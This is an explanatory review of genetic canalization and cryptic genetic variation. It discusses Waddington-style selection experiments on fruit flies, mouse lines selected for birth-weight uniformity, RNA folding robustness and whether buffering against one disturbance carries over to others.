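The fish in the model were all equally sensitive to salt. In a real population, genes would make some individuals more sensitive than others. These differences are invisible while the salinity stays constant, so selection can't act on them. They are an example of cryptic genetic variation.

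Suppose that the genetic variance in length is 1 mm² in the usual water and that sensitivity to salt has a variance of 0.09 among fish. If the differences in sensitivity are unrelated to the differences in length, a change in salinity of $e$ raises the genetic variance to

$$V_G(e)=1+0.09e^2.$$

The genetic variance in length rises from 1 with no change in salinity to 4.24 with 6 extra grams of salt per litre. No gene has changed, but genetic differences that previously had no effect on the fish's length now account for most of that variance.

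When a condition is rare, selection is too weak either to remove these differences or to build buffering against the condition. A variant that lowers fitness by 1 percent in every generation will usually disappear. If it does so only once in 1,000 generations, it lowers fitness by an average of 0.001 percent per generation, and drift outweighs selection unless the population has more than 50,000 breeding individuals. By contrast, *Environmental effects on genetic variance are likely to constrain adaptation in novel environments* suggests that adaptation to a predictable environment probably erodes genetic differences in how organisms respond to it, provided that selection on those responses is strong.

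The rare condition can also be a combination of genes. A recessive variant, for example, affects only individuals with two copies. If one in 1,000 copies of a gene carries the variant, only about one individual in a million has two copies of it, so selection has little opportunity to remove it.

Waddington demonstrated hidden genetic variation in fruit flies in 1953. After he exposed developing flies to heat, some lacked a small vein that normally crosses the wing. He bred from these flies and eventually obtained lines in which most flies lacked the vein even without heat. The genetic differences must have been present from the start, because highly inbred lines, which have almost no genetic variation, didn't respond to selection after similar treatment. Other researchers found similar hidden variation in the bristles of flies and the whiskers of mice when a mutation disturbed development.

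Rutherford and Lindquist later impaired Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold correctly, and many previously hidden differences appeared in fruit flies. The natural conclusion was that Hsp90 had evolved to suppress these differences, and that the heat in Waddington's experiments had overwhelmed a similar buffer.

### Hidden variation without a buffer

Hermisson and Wagner object that hidden variation can appear in new conditions even if organisms have no evolved buffering. Suppose that new mutations in the lake fish come in two equally common types:

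| Mutation | Effect on length in fresh water | Effect on length in salty water | What happens in a freshwater lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshwater mutation | 2 mm | None | Selection keeps it rare |
| Saltwater mutation | None | 2 mm | It can accumulate |

The average squared effect of a new mutation is 2 mm² in both kinds of water, so the fish are no better buffered against mutations in fresh water than in salt. But selection in the lake has removed most of the mutations that have an effect in fresh water, while mutations that have an effect only in salt water have accumulated. If the lake turns salty, the accumulated mutations all take effect at once, and the fish become much more variable.

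The variation could increase even if salty water made the fish more robust. If each saltwater mutation changed length by only 1 mm, the average squared effect of a new mutation would be 0.5 mm² in salty water, a quarter of its value in fresh water. The fish would still become more variable in length in salty water if enough saltwater mutations had accumulated.

Earlier researchers drew a different conclusion because of the model they used. Rendel and Sheldon selected flies for constant bristle number. Rendel assumed that genes and environment together determine a single hidden quantity, the liability, which development converts into a visible trait. Where the curve relating liability to the trait is flat, large differences in liability produce almost no visible differences. A mutation or heat can shift the population to a steeper part of the curve, where the differences show.

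If a trait depends on only one hidden quantity, an increase in visible variation must mean that the curve is steeper and the trait less buffered. In the lake example, however, the freshwater and saltwater mutations act on two different quantities, and a change of water makes the trait more sensitive to one and less sensitive to the other. Hermisson and Wagner calculated that such differences in how genes interact, if strong enough, could explain all the hidden variation that researchers had taken as evidence of genetic canalization. They found signs of these interactions in the original reports of every suspected case.

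If the objection is right, hidden variation should not appear when past selection hasn't made a population's members alike. Gibson and van Helden came close to testing this in 1997. They studied halteres, the small balancing organs behind a fly's wings, in lines from different wild populations. Selection had probably not pushed the halteres in these lines towards a single best form. A mutation that disturbs haltere development did not make the lines differ more from one another.

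A more direct test is to measure the effects of new mutations, which selection has not had time to act on. Elena and Lenski did this in *E. coli* and found no evidence that the bacteria had become more robust to mutation as they evolved in the laboratory. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness to, New Mutations*, a study of yeast, shows that a gene can change the effects of many new mutations without making them smaller overall. According to its introduction, no one had yet shown that any specific gene product makes organisms more robust to naturally occurring mutations.

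Hermisson and Wagner conclude that there is no convincing proof of genetic canalization, while environmental robustness is well established. Environmental robustness is easier to test because experimenters can raise genetically identical organisms in different conditions, so hidden genetic differences cannot confuse the result.

### Does genetic variation increase in new environments?

With or without a buffer, hidden differences should often make populations more genetically variable in new environments. The evidence is mixed, as Riley, Oostra and Plaistow (2023) note in *Does the definition of a novel environment affect the ability to detect cryptic genetic variation?* They suspected that earlier analyses had combined different kinds of novelty. An absolutely new environment contains something the population has never met, such as a predator or pollutant. An extreme environment takes a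 familiar condition, such as temperature, beyond its usual range or frequency. Absolutely new environments should reveal more hidden variation than extreme ones, because selection has had no chance to shape responses to them.

Riley and colleagues combined 37 estimates from 21 studies of 20 species, nearly half of them from insects. Each estimate compares the total genetic variance of several traits in a familiar and a new environment, and a positive number means more variance in the new one:

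| Estimates | Number | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 0.02 | −0.32 to 0.36 |
| Broad-sense variance | 21 | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.98 |
| Narrow-sense variance | 16 | −0.45 | −0.86 to −0.04 |

On average, genetic variance did not change, and whether the environment was absolutely new or extreme made no detectable difference. Narrow-sense variance fell in new environments. It includes only the separate effects of gene variants, which parents pass on predictably. Broad-sense variance also includes interactions among gene variants, as well as some non-genetic influences such as the mother's condition. Riley and colleagues describe it as increasing, but the confidence interval for the change includes zero.

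The estimates varied widely around the average, and differences between studies accounted for about 80 percent of that variation. The classification of environments is also uncertain because it relied on what the original researchers wrote about each population's past, which biologists rarely know in detail. For instance, a lake fish may have had ancestors in the sea, so salt might be less new to it than it seems.

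The results for stress are somewhat different. Rowiński and Rogell (2017), in *Environmental stress correlates with increases in both genetic and residual variances*, combined animal studies that compared stressful with benign conditions. Heritability, the share of a trait's variation that is due to genes, did not consistently rise or fall under stress. But heritability can stay the same while genetic and other variation both double, so they also analysed each relative to the trait's average. Under severe stress, genetic and other variation were both higher for life-history traits, which concern growth, survival and reproduction, but not for traits of physical form.

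This only partly supports the release of hidden variation. Stress can be familiar to the organism, and it often lowers the average of a life-history trait. If the average number of eggs halves while the standard deviation stays the same, relative variation doubles without any hidden differences appearing. Most classic studies of canalization concern form, for which Rowiński and Rogell found no increase in variation.

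Experiments on heat give little sign of a general rule either. *Species-specific effects of thermal stress on the expression of genetic variation* describes tests of 25 traits in six species of plants and animals. Heat stress changed the measured genetic variation in only 25 of 75 analyses, and most of those 25 were in one species that reproduces by cloning. Variation increased in 11 of them and decreased in 14.

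None of these comparisons directly measures buffering, because they measure variation (the differences among individuals) rather than variability (a trait's tendency to change). If every fish in the lake grew 3 mm longer in salty water, the population would be very sensitive to salt, but its genetic variance would not change.

*Hidden genetic variation in plasticity provides the potential for rapid adaptation to novel environments* (2023) reports that when a Sicilian daisy was transplanted to a new environment, its average fitness fell by 87 percent and the genetic variance in fitness tripled. The fall suggests that the plants had little protection against the new conditions, though a harsh site might reduce the fitness of any daisy, including one adapted to it. The genotypes with the highest fitness in the new environment had the lowest fitness at the native site, so selection at the native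 site would have worked against them.

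## What happened when flies were selected for a constant form?

Selecting fruit flies for a constant form usually made them more alike, and in several experiments it also made them less sensitive to temperature. It did not reliably reduce the random differences between their left and right sides. Experimenters rarely exposed the selected flies to a kind of stress that was absent during selection, so the claim that selection protects only against familiar conditions has had little direct testing.

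### Bar eyes at two temperatures

In 1960, Waddington reduced the effect of temperature on Bar-eyed flies to a small fraction of its original size. He managed this only by selecting whole families, which must have caused a lot of inbreeding. In their 1966 experiment, Waddington and Robertson selected individual flies instead. They started two lines from each of ten stocks. In the canalizing lines, they bred from small-eyed flies raised in the cold and large-eyed flies raised in the warm. In the opposite lines, they did the reverse.

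Falconer (1990), in *Selection in different environments*, calls selection antagonistic when it pushes a trait against the effect of the environment, as in the canalizing lines. Selection is synergistic when both push the same way, as in the opposite lines. These are the average numbers of facets per eye, with both kinds of line measured at generation 9:

| Flies | 18°C | 25°C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
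| Males, founders | 163.9 | 98.5 | 65.4 |
| Males, canalizing lines | 197.4 | 142.6 | 54.8 |
| Males, opposite lines | 164.1 | 88.7 | 75.4 |
| Females, founders | 137.8 | 83.1 | 54.7 |
| Females, canalizing lines | 157.5 | 117.0 | 40.5 |
| Females, opposite lines | 133.8 | 71.9 | 61.9 |

In the canalizing lines, Waddington and Robertson had selected for small eyes in the cold, yet the males' eyes grew by about 34 facets there. The gap narrowed because the eyes grew more in the warmth, by 44 facets. The founders apparently carried many gene variants that enlarge the eye at any temperature, and selection in the warm batch favored them.

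The change was larger relative to eye size than the raw gap suggests. Male founders had eyes 66 percent larger in the cold than in the warmth, compared with 38 percent in the canalizing lines and 85 percent in the opposite lines. But the Bar mutation shrinks the eye, so larger eyes are closer to normal. Selection may have weakened the mutation's effect, and with it the mutation's sensitivity to temperature, without producing a buffer that would work in flies without the mutation.

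### Why did the flies vary more at each temperature?

Variation among flies at a single temperature rose in the canalizing lines, but it rose more in the opposite lines. These are the coefficients of variation, in percent:

| Flies | Founders | Canalizing lines | Opposite lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, 18°C | 13.0 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Females, 18°C | 14.4 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| Males, 25°C | 15.8 | 20.3 | 27.3 |
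| Females, 25°C | 14.4 | 18.6 | 26.5 |

Two features of the design could have raised variation in both kinds of line. One is selection for two optima at once, which tends to keep gene variants for both large and small eyes in the population.

The other is the small number of parents, ten males and ten females per line in each generation. With 20 parents, a population loses at least one fortieth of its genetic diversity per generation, or about 20 percent over nine generations. The accompanying inbreeding can disturb development and make flies more variable.

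Neither feature explains why the opposite lines varied more, since both kinds of line had the same number of parents and both had two optima. The difference was also fairly consistent. Each founder stock produced one line of each kind, which allows 40 paired comparisons across the two sexes and two temperatures. The canalizing line varied less in 33 of them.

Waddington and Robertson proposed that the canalizing lines had become better buffered against small differences in their surroundings, and probably against genetic differences too. If so, protection against a seven-degree change carried over to the minor disturbances within one incubator. But the same pattern would appear if the canalizing lines had gained nothing and selection for sensitivity had made the opposite lines more fragile. Comparing the lines with their founders can't settle this, because variation rose above the founders'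 level in both kinds of line.

The researchers drew no general conclusion from these figures. One of the ten canalizing lines was more variable than one of the opposite lines, and they thought a different founder stock might have reversed the result.

### The repeat on a wing vein

Two years later, Scharloo, Schuitema and colleagues applied the same scheme to flies with a mutation that affects the fourth vein of the wing (*Selection on temperature sensitivity of the expression of a cubitus interruptus mutant*, 1968). In these flies the vein is longer, relative to the wing, at 22.5°C than at 27.5°C. To reduce the difference, they bred from the flies with the shortest veins in the cool batch and the longest in the warm batch.

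They also varied the mating. In some lines the selected flies mated at random, as in Waddington and Robertson's experiment. In others, the researchers mated females from one temperature with males from the other.

With random mating, the difference in form between the temperatures fell almost to zero by generation 7. It then returned to half its original value, although selection continued. With forced mating, the difference hardly changed. Selection for more sensitivity to temperature was easier, and the difference more than doubled within five to ten generations.

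This repeat confirms in another mutant and another organ that selection can reduce sensitivity to temperature, but it also shows that the gain may not last. A gain in the opposite direction also shrank in the Bar experiment, where the gap in males of the opposite lines reached 88 facets at generation 4 and then fell back to 75.

In earlier experiments at a constant 25°C, Scharloo and colleagues had also selected for both extremes, without selecting on temperature sensitivity. Environmental variance did not change when the flies mated at random, but it increased when flies from opposite extremes had to mate. Waddington and Robertson let their flies mate at random, so selection for two optima may have increased the genetic differences among the flies without making their development less stable.

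### A wider zone for two bristles

Rendel and Sheldon selected directly for low variance, which avoids the problem of two optima. But without an unselected baseline, the difference in temperature sensitivity between their low-variance and high-variance lines could mean that the low-variance lines became less sensitive, the high-variance lines became more sensitive, or both.

Selection for high variance appeared to have no effect, so the high-variance lines may have stayed close to the unselected mutant stock. This favours real protection, because those lines could then serve as a rough substitute for the missing baseline. The substitute is only rough because their temperature sensitivity could have increased even though their variance did not.

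*Selection for and against a canalized phenotype in Drosophila melanogaster* (Young, 1967) reports that after more than 120 generations, the low-variance line was still less sensitive to temperature, and its zone for two bristles was about twice as wide as in the high-variance line. This zone is the range of the hidden quantity in Rendel's model over which a fly grows exactly two bristles.

A wider zone could protect against temperature. Suppose, using invented widths, that the zone is two standard deviations wide in one line and four in another, and that the average fly is in the middle of it. Then 68 percent of flies in the first line and 95 percent in the second have two bristles. If heat shifts the hidden quantity by one standard deviation, these figures fall to 48 and 84 percent.

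In this model, salt, crowding and a mutation would all have the same effect if they moved the hidden quantity by the same amount. The model therefore predicts that selection for low variance would protect against all of them. Hermisson and Wagner's objection applies here too, because a trait that depends on several hidden quantities could have a wide zone for one and a narrow zone for another. Raising the low-variance flies on salty food would be a simple way to test the model's prediction.

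### The same average with different parents

Flies normally have four bristles on the scutellum, a plate at the back of the thorax, and the number hardly varies. Young tried to alter the buffering that keeps it constant, starting from a stock in which many flies had three or five bristles. He bred one line only from parents with four. In a second line, he mated mothers with five to fathers with three, so each pair still averaged four. He chose the parents of a control line at random.

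After 18 generations, the line from four-bristle parents had more flies with four bristles and less variation than the line from mismatched parents. Selection for and against canalization could explain this, but Young pointed out that selection could also produce more four-bristle flies without changing the buffering. The mothers in his matings looked normal and the fathers had the scute mutation, which reduces the number of bristles. Four bristles is a high number for a scute fly but a low number for a normal-looking fly from this stock. Choosing parents with four bristles could therefore raise the average of the scute flies and lower the average of the others, bringing both nearer to four.

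The width of the four-bristle zone would distinguish the two explanations, but too few flies fell outside it on both sides for Young to measure it reliably. The widths of the neighbouring zones did not differ consistently between the lines.

In generation 18, some scute flies with four bristles had them in the wrong places. Among males, the share with misplaced bristles was 8.5 percent in the line from four-bristle parents, 12 percent in the control line and 28 percent in the line from mismatched parents. Among females, the shares were 24.5, 23 and 41 percent. Almost all of the difference between the selected lines therefore comes from selection making the mismatched line worse. The same could be true of Waddington and Robertson's lines.

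### Swapping steady and changing temperatures

Some experiments changed the conditions after selection. In work published in 1974, researchers selected flies for a constant number of bristles in two environments, one with a constant temperature and one with a temperature that varied between 20 and 29°C. The average number of bristles held steady in both, and genetic and environmental variance fell.

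Selection for constancy can't explain all of the improvement, because environmental variance and the asymmetry between left and right also fell in both control lines. Something else about life in the laboratory probably contributed, such as natural selection for steadier development. In the selected lines, asymmetry fell significantly only where the temperature varied.

The researchers then raised samples of each line in the other environment. Variation tended to rise in flies moved to the changing temperature and fall in flies moved to the constant one. A changing temperature would make almost any flies more variable, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of what selection did. It is better to compare flies that were selected in different environments but raised in the same one. For example, if flies selected at a constant temperature had a variance of 5 when raised under changing temperatures,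 and flies selected under changing temperatures had a variance of 4, the difference of 1 would measure the protection that the first group lacked.

The result at generation 39 is more informative. By then, flies from the changing environment became more variable when they moved to the constant temperature. A steady environment should have been easier for them, so selection under varied conditions may have specialized their development for fluctuations.

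The rise has other possible explanations. The move could have exposed hidden genetic differences without any failure of buffering, as in the lake where saltwater mutations accumulate unseen. The rise may also have been due to chance, since swaps in other generations tended to give the opposite result. The change was also mild, because the flies met a new temperature pattern, not a new type of stress.

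A recent experiment on survival and egg-laying also found that exposure to variation can have drawbacks. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept flies for 11 generations under one of three temperature regimes. The temperature stayed at 27°C, rose and fell through eight values between 21 and 33°C in a fixed daily cycle, or took the same eight values in an order that the researchers reshuffled every week. They then tested the flies at five temperatures from 23 to 31°C.

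To separate evolved changes from the direct effects of the parents' environment, Vinton and colleagues raised some flies for two generations at 27°C before the test. Among these, flies from the predictable cycle survived better, while flies from the random regime laid fewer eggs. Both regimes had the same temperature range, so the amount of variation alone did not determine what the flies gained. The experiment did not select for constant form, and every test temperature lay within the range the varied regimes had covered.

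### Wings that vary less but are no more symmetrical

All the experiments that clearly reduced sensitivity to temperature used mutants, whereas Pélabon and colleagues studied normal wings. They had unselected controls and lines under stabilizing, disruptive and fluctuating selection. In the disruptive lines, they bred from both extremes. In the fluctuating lines, they selected for high or low scores, depending on which would bring the average back to its starting value.

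They measured two features of wing shape that made up the selection score, the distance between two long veins and the position of a cross-vein. They also measured wing size, which they did not select on. The table shows how the variance in the selected lines differed from that in the controls:

| What varied | Selection | Vein distance | Cross-vein position | Wing size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between flies | Stabilizing | −22% | −43% | −9% |
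| | Fluctuating | −37% | −46% | −46% |
| | Disruptive | +412% | +530% | −16% |
| Left-right asymmetry | Stabilizing | +7% | +5% | +5% |
| | Fluctuating | +13% | +22% | +33% |
| | Disruptive | +72% | +64% | +40% |

Asymmetry rose under every kind of selection, even though some kinds increased the differences between flies and others reduced them. Pélabon and colleagues suggest that natural selection had already adjusted the flies' development well, so any rapid genetic change would disturb it. Under stabilizing selection, though, each rise was smaller than its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that stabilizing selection failed to reduce asymmetry than that it increased it.

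Twenty generations of indirect selection might not have been enough to reduce asymmetry. In the control flies, random developmental noise accounted for 28 percent of the variance in cross-vein position on a single wing and 21 percent of the variance in vein distance, so a fly with steadier development would have had a somewhat better chance of having an average wing and becoming a parent. But one fly's asymmetry is a poor guide to how steady its development is. Carter and Houle (2011) estimated that only 0 to 1 percent of the variation in wing asymmetry is heritable, although the heritability of the underlying instability could be as high as 20 percent.

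Carter and Houle reduced asymmetry by selecting for it directly. This makes it less likely that the flies had no protection left to gain, and suggests that natural selection had not adjusted their development perfectly. The fact that selection for a constant shape did not also make the flies more symmetric is therefore evidence of separate mechanisms, though the weak heritability limits how much one can conclude.

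The fall in wing-size variation, an apparent benefit to an unselected trait, was statistically significant only under fluctuating selection. Under stabilizing selection, it was small. Inbreeding would make flies within a line more alike, but it should also make the replicate lines diverge, and Pélabon and colleagues found no sign of that. They consider it more likely that selection removed gene variants, made development less sensitive to disturbance, or both. They raised all the flies at 25°C, so their measurements cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

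An earlier experiment by Scharloo, Hoogmoed and Ter Kuile had a more encouraging result. According to Pélabon and colleagues, stabilizing selection in that experiment made the flies less sensitive to their environment and reduced asymmetry. But selection began immediately after the researchers introduced a mutation, which may have disturbed development. The flies could have improved because they were recovering from that disturbance, as the insecticide-resistant blowflies did.

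The same doubt applies to the Bar eyes, the wing vein and the scute bristles. A mutation can expose a trait to disturbances that a normal fly already resists, which leaves selection more room to improve the trait's resistance. Selection may have less room to do this for ordinary body parts. For example, Bos's *The influence of disruptive selection on body size* mentions an earlier experiment in which stabilizing selection on thorax length did not change how much the flies varied.

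### Hungry mice

Temperature is a poor choice for testing protection against unfamiliar perturbations, because flies have always experienced temperature changes. A stronger test would be to select flies for constant form at several temperatures and then raise them on salty food. Measuring transfer would require two baselines, an unselected line and a line selected for constant form on salty food.

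None of the fly experiments here had this design, but two mouse lines from Spain come closer in one respect. Researchers selected one line for uniform birth weights and the other for variable ones, feeding both without restriction. *Effect of feed restriction on the environmental variability of birth weight* describes a test in the twelfth generation, when 20 young females from each line got 75 percent of the usual amount of food. In the variable line, 65 percent of these females were alive at ten weeks, compared with all of those on full rations. Underfed mice in the uniform line survived significantly better than those in the variable line.

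The uniform line also coped better in later generations, when food was restricted less severely. After a period of restricted feeding, its females returned to normal weight within a week or two, while those in the variable line stayed slightly lighter. El-Ouazizi El-Kahia, Formoso-Rafferty and colleagues (2023), in *Differential sensitivity of climate conditions on birth weight genetic values in mice*, found that birth weights in the uniform line depended less on the highest temperature in the week before birth.

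Hunger was absent during selection, so these results are the best evidence here that selection for a constant form can protect against a new stress. But the researchers compared the uniform line with the variable line, not with an unselected line, so the difference may have arisen because selection for variability weakened the variable line. The uniform line also had higher survival and larger litters when food was plentiful, and mice in better general health would probably withstand hunger better even if their development were no more buffered.

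The selected trait itself gives little evidence of broader buffering. When the mothers were short of food during reproduction, variation in their pups' birth weights fell by 5 percent in the uniform line and 18 percent in the variable line. Hunger therefore produced no extra variation in either line for a buffer to suppress.

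## Does buffering against one disturbance protect organisms against others?

Buffering carries over when two disturbances act through the same mechanism. Heat and mutation can both make an RNA molecule lose its shape by overcoming the same energy difference, so a molecule that resists one tends to resist the other. In flies, the mechanisms that buffer against mutation, temperature and developmental noise seem to be at least partly separate. Populations that adapt to one harsh environment often do better in others, but most of these experiments measure growth, survival or reproduction, which can improve without any trait becoming more constant.

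### Why robustness to mutation might be a by-product

According to the congruence hypothesis, selection for robustness to the environment also produces robustness to mutation, or genetic canalization. This would explain how canalization could evolve even though direct selection for it is usually weak. As de Visser and colleagues explain, the new mutations in each generation typically add only a thousandth to a hundredth as much variance to a trait as the environment does. If one mechanism reduces the effects of both, the environment can provide nearly all the selection for it.

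The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested an early version of this idea in 1930 to explain why one working copy of a gene is often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal needs 40 units of an enzyme in normal weather and 90 in a heatwave. Selection favours animals that make 100 units, 50 from each of their two copies of the gene. If a mutation disables one copy, the extra capacity that evolved for heatwaves still protects the animal in normal weather, because the remaining 50 units are more than the 40 it needs. They would not be enough in a heatwave.

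### Heat and mutation in RNA

RNA is the clearest case because the physics is well understood. An RNA molecule is a chain of units called bases, and it folds up as some of them pair with one another. Heat jostles the chain, so it spends part of its time in other shapes. If it has one main rival shape, the time it spends there depends on the energy gap $\Delta G$ between the two:

$$\frac{\text{time in the rival shape}}{\text{time in the usual shape}}=e^{-\Delta G/RT}.$$

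Here $T$ is the absolute temperature and $R$ is the gas constant. A mutation replaces one base, which can strengthen or weaken either shape and so change the gap. The following example uses two invented molecules at 37°C and a mutation that narrows the gap by 2 kilocalories per mole:

| Energy gap before the mutation | Time in the rival shape before | Time in the rival shape after |
|---|---|---|
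| 1 kcal/mol | 16% | 84% |
| 4 kcal/mol | 0.2% | 4% |

The second molecule keeps its shape better in both columns because heat and mutation have to overcome the same gap. Selection for a shape that heat rarely disturbs would widen that gap, which would also protect the molecule against mutations it had never had. In a 2000 computational study of RNA folding, Ancel and Fontana found that the shapes that were robust to heat were also robust to mutation.

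Shu, Bo and colleagues (2007), in *In silico genetic robustness analysis of microRNA secondary structures*, looked for the same link in natural molecules. They studied 1,082 microRNA precursors from six animal species. MicroRNAs are short RNAs that regulate genes, and their precursors fold into hairpins. The researchers used a program to predict the shape of each precursor and of every version with one base changed, then counted the versions whose predicted shape stayed close to the original. They compared each precursor with 1,000 artificial sequences that fold into similar hairpins. Of the natural precursors, 73 percent were significantly more robust to mutation than the artificial hairpins, 84 percent were more stable against heat, and 61 percent were both.

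The finding that 61 percent of the precursors have both properties is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the same share (0.73 × 0.84) would have both by chance if the properties were unrelated. The correlation of 0.40 between the two kinds of robustness is better evidence, and it means that stability against heat accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in robustness to mutation.

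It is also unclear how the microRNAs became robust. Borenstein and Ruppin, whose work Shu and colleagues discuss, also found that microRNA precursors are unusually robust to mutation. But most of the extra stability against heat disappeared when they compared the precursors with artificial hairpins generated in a different way. They concluded that selection had favoured robustness to mutation directly. The physical link between robustness to heat and robustness to mutation in RNA doesn't depend on this dispute, but microRNAs are not yet good evidence that one evolved as a by-product of the other.

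### Gene networks that settle

Robustness to mutation can also be a by-product of something other than robustness to the environment. Siegal and Bergman (2002) simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off. In models of this kind, the activity $s_i$ of gene $i$ at each step depends on the activity of the others at the step before:

$$s_i(t+1)=f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t)\Big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$, and $f$ keeps the activity within limits. Development succeeds if the activities settle into a steady pattern. Selection for settling made the networks less sensitive to mutations in the weights $w_{ij}$, even when it did not favour any particular pattern. This may be because a network that settles easily damps small changes in activity, including those that a mutation causes.

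Some biologists cite this result in support of congruence, but de Visser and colleagues call the robustness intrinsic because nothing in the environment disturbs the simulated networks. This seems right, since the model contains no environmental robustness that could have carried over to mutations. They also leave open whether gene networks that settle are generally robust to mutation.

### Heat-shock proteins

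Proteins, like RNA, can lose their shape through heat or mutation. Chaperones are proteins that help others fold correctly, and many are heat-shock proteins, which become more important when a cell overheats. Flies with extra copies of the gene for one of them, Hsp70, recover faster from a heat shock. In the bacterium *E. coli*, strains that had accumulated harmful mutations regained fitness when they made more of another chaperone, GroEL. It makes sense that a protein that refolds heat-damaged enzymes would also help enzymes that a mutation has made unstable.

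When researchers impair Hsp90 in flies and the plant *Arabidopsis*, hidden genetic differences appear. The GroEL result is better evidence of buffering because it involves mutations already known to be harmful. Heat-shock proteins also have essential functions in unstressed cells, so buffering may not be why they evolved.

Hsp90 doesn't protect against every disturbance. De Visser and colleagues report that in Rutherford's work on flies, Hsp90 made bristle number and the length of a wing vein more robust to the external environment but did not reduce random differences between left and right. Scharloo found the opposite in 1988. He made the bristles of one line of flies more symmetrical, but the environment still caused as much variation among the flies as before. So buffering against the environment and buffering against random left-right differences can each change without the other.

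A survey of 262 limb traits in fetal mice seems to contradict this. The traits that varied more between the left and right sides also varied more with the environment, as expected if the two kinds of buffering shared mechanisms. But the same correlation could arise if strong selection on the most important traits produced separate buffers against both disturbances, or if the traits depend on different numbers of genes.

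### Tests of congruence in flies

The genetic evidence from mice described earlier suggested that the gene variants that buffer against mutation differ from those that buffer against the environment. Experiments on flies mostly support this. In *A Study of Canalization and Developmental Stability in the Sternopleural Bristle System*, Dworkin (2005) exposed a panel of fly lines from the wild to genetic and environmental disturbances and counted the bristles on the side of the body. He found no evidence that a common mechanism buffered against both, although at least one form of canalization (buffering against disturbance) was related to left-right symmetry.

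*Genetic and environmental canalization are not associated among altitudinally varying populations* (Pesevski and Dworkin, 2020) compares two natural populations of African flies. Flies from 3,070 metres in Ethiopia have larger wings than flies from 530 metres in Zambia, and earlier experiments with induced mutations had shown that the Ethiopian flies are less robust to mutation. Wing vein defects are also more common in the Ethiopian flies, appearing in 26.7 percent of females and 22.0 percent of males, compared with 10.6 percent and 12.2 percent in the Zambian flies.

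If one mechanism buffered against both mutation and the environment, the high-altitude flies should also have been more sensitive to their surroundings. To test this, Pesevski and Dworkin measured variation among flies of the same partly inbred strain, raised other flies at 18, 24 and 28°C, and compared left and right wings. The high-altitude flies varied about as much within strains as the low-altitude flies did, and their wings were not consistently less symmetrical.

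Strains with more defects should also have been more variable, so congruence predicts positive correlations in this table. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Variation within a strain | Correlation with defects, high altitude | Correlation with defects, low altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Wing size | −0.28 (−0.55 to 0.05) | −0.01 (−0.46 to 0.45) |
| Wing shape | 0.16 (−0.26 to 0.53) | 0.34 (−0.24 to 0.74) |
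| Cell density | −0.04 (−0.44 to 0.37) | 0.36 (−0.08 to 0.68) |

Only the high-altitude result for wing size rules out a sizeable positive correlation. The other intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate one. The comparison between populations is stronger evidence against a correlation, because defects more than doubled in females without a matching rise in variation.

One result does point towards congruence. The average wing size of the high-altitude flies may have changed more with temperature. Other researchers found a similar hint when they selected low-altitude flies for larger wings. In one of three lines, wing defects became much more common at 31°C. Pesevski and Dworkin saw no such increase in their high-altitude flies at 28°C, but that may not have been hot enough.

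The study also compared only one population of each kind and measured asymmetry in just two strains from each. It used vein defects to measure sensitivity to mutation, but size, shape and cell density to measure sensitivity to the environment. The high-altitude flies probably lost robustness to mutation as a side effect of evolving larger wings. They didn't become clearly more variable, which suggests that separate mechanisms buffer against mutation and the environment, but the study didn't test whether selection for environmental robustness would also have made them more robust to mutation.

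### Fitness and constancy

There is much more evidence on whether adapting to one environment helps a population in another. In experimental evolution, researchers keep a population in chosen conditions for many generations and let natural selection act. They then measure fitness, or a part of it such as growth rate or the number of eggs laid.

An organism can become fitter in a new environment without becoming better buffered against the change. Suppose a microbe's growth rate is 1.0 at 20°C and 0.6 at 35°C, and evolution doubles both rates, to 2.0 and 1.2. The heat still reduces its growth by 40 percent.

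Real populations behave similarly. In Vinton and colleagues' flies, average survival and egg numbers evolved, but the three regimes did not detectably differ in how a change in temperature affected these traits. Ketola and Kronholm (2023) found in *Experimental evolution of evolutionary potential in fluctuating environments* that strains from fluctuating environments had more environmental variation than strains from constant ones. Adapting to a changeable environment can therefore make a population less uniform.

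### Flies in hot and cold cycles

Few biological experiments have both of the baselines needed to measure transfer, but one on flies does (Tobler, Hermisson and Schlötterer, 2015, *Parallel trait adaptation across opposing thermal environments in experimental Drosophila melanogaster populations*). The researchers kept five populations in a hot regime that switched between 18 and 28°C every day and five in a cold regime that switched between 10 and 20°C. After 75 generations in the hot regime and 43 in the cold one, they compared the flies with a reconstruction of their ancestors.

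To measure fitness, they put 40 females from a population in a bottle with 60 white-eyed females of a standard strain and later counted the adult offspring. The more offspring without white eyes, the fitter the population. These are the approximate gains over the ancestors:

| Flies from | Hot regime | Cold regime | Constant 23°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot regime | 50% | 15% | Small |
| Cold regime | 20% | 20% | Almost none |

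Each population improved in the other's regime as well as its own, although the researchers had expected improvement only in its own. The cold-regime flies gained 20 percent in the hot regime, compared with 50 percent for flies that had evolved there, a transfer fraction of about 0.4. In the other direction, the fraction was about 0.75, but this figure is uncertain because the two populations did not differ significantly in the cold regime and the hot-regime flies had more generations to adapt.

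The flies gained less at a constant 23°C than in the hot and cold regimes, so adaptation to laboratory food and crowding can't fully explain the transfer. Tobler and colleagues concluded that the common stress was the speed of the temperature changes. When the incubators warmed up, the air in the bottles warmed by most of the ten degrees in about half an hour, which is probably faster than wild flies usually experience. The hot and cold regimes were therefore less different than they looked, and the flies had adapted partly to a stress they shared.

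Both populations also tended to resist extreme temperatures better than their ancestors. They stayed on their feet longer at 38.5°C and generally recovered faster after four hours at 0°C, although neither temperature had occurred during the experiment. A daily ten-degree swing may strain some of the same parts of a fly's physiology as extreme heat or cold.

Slower changes had a different effect. In *Indirect selection of thermal tolerance during experimental evolution of Drosophila melanogaster*, Condon, Acharya and colleagues (2015) studied flies from populations that had been switched between 16 and 25°C every four weeks for about three years. At 39.5°C, these flies collapsed after a median of 7.2 minutes, compared with 8.6 minutes for flies from populations kept at 16°C and 8.5 minutes for those kept at 25°C. Four weeks is roughly a generation for these flies, so few of them may have had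 to cope with both temperatures.

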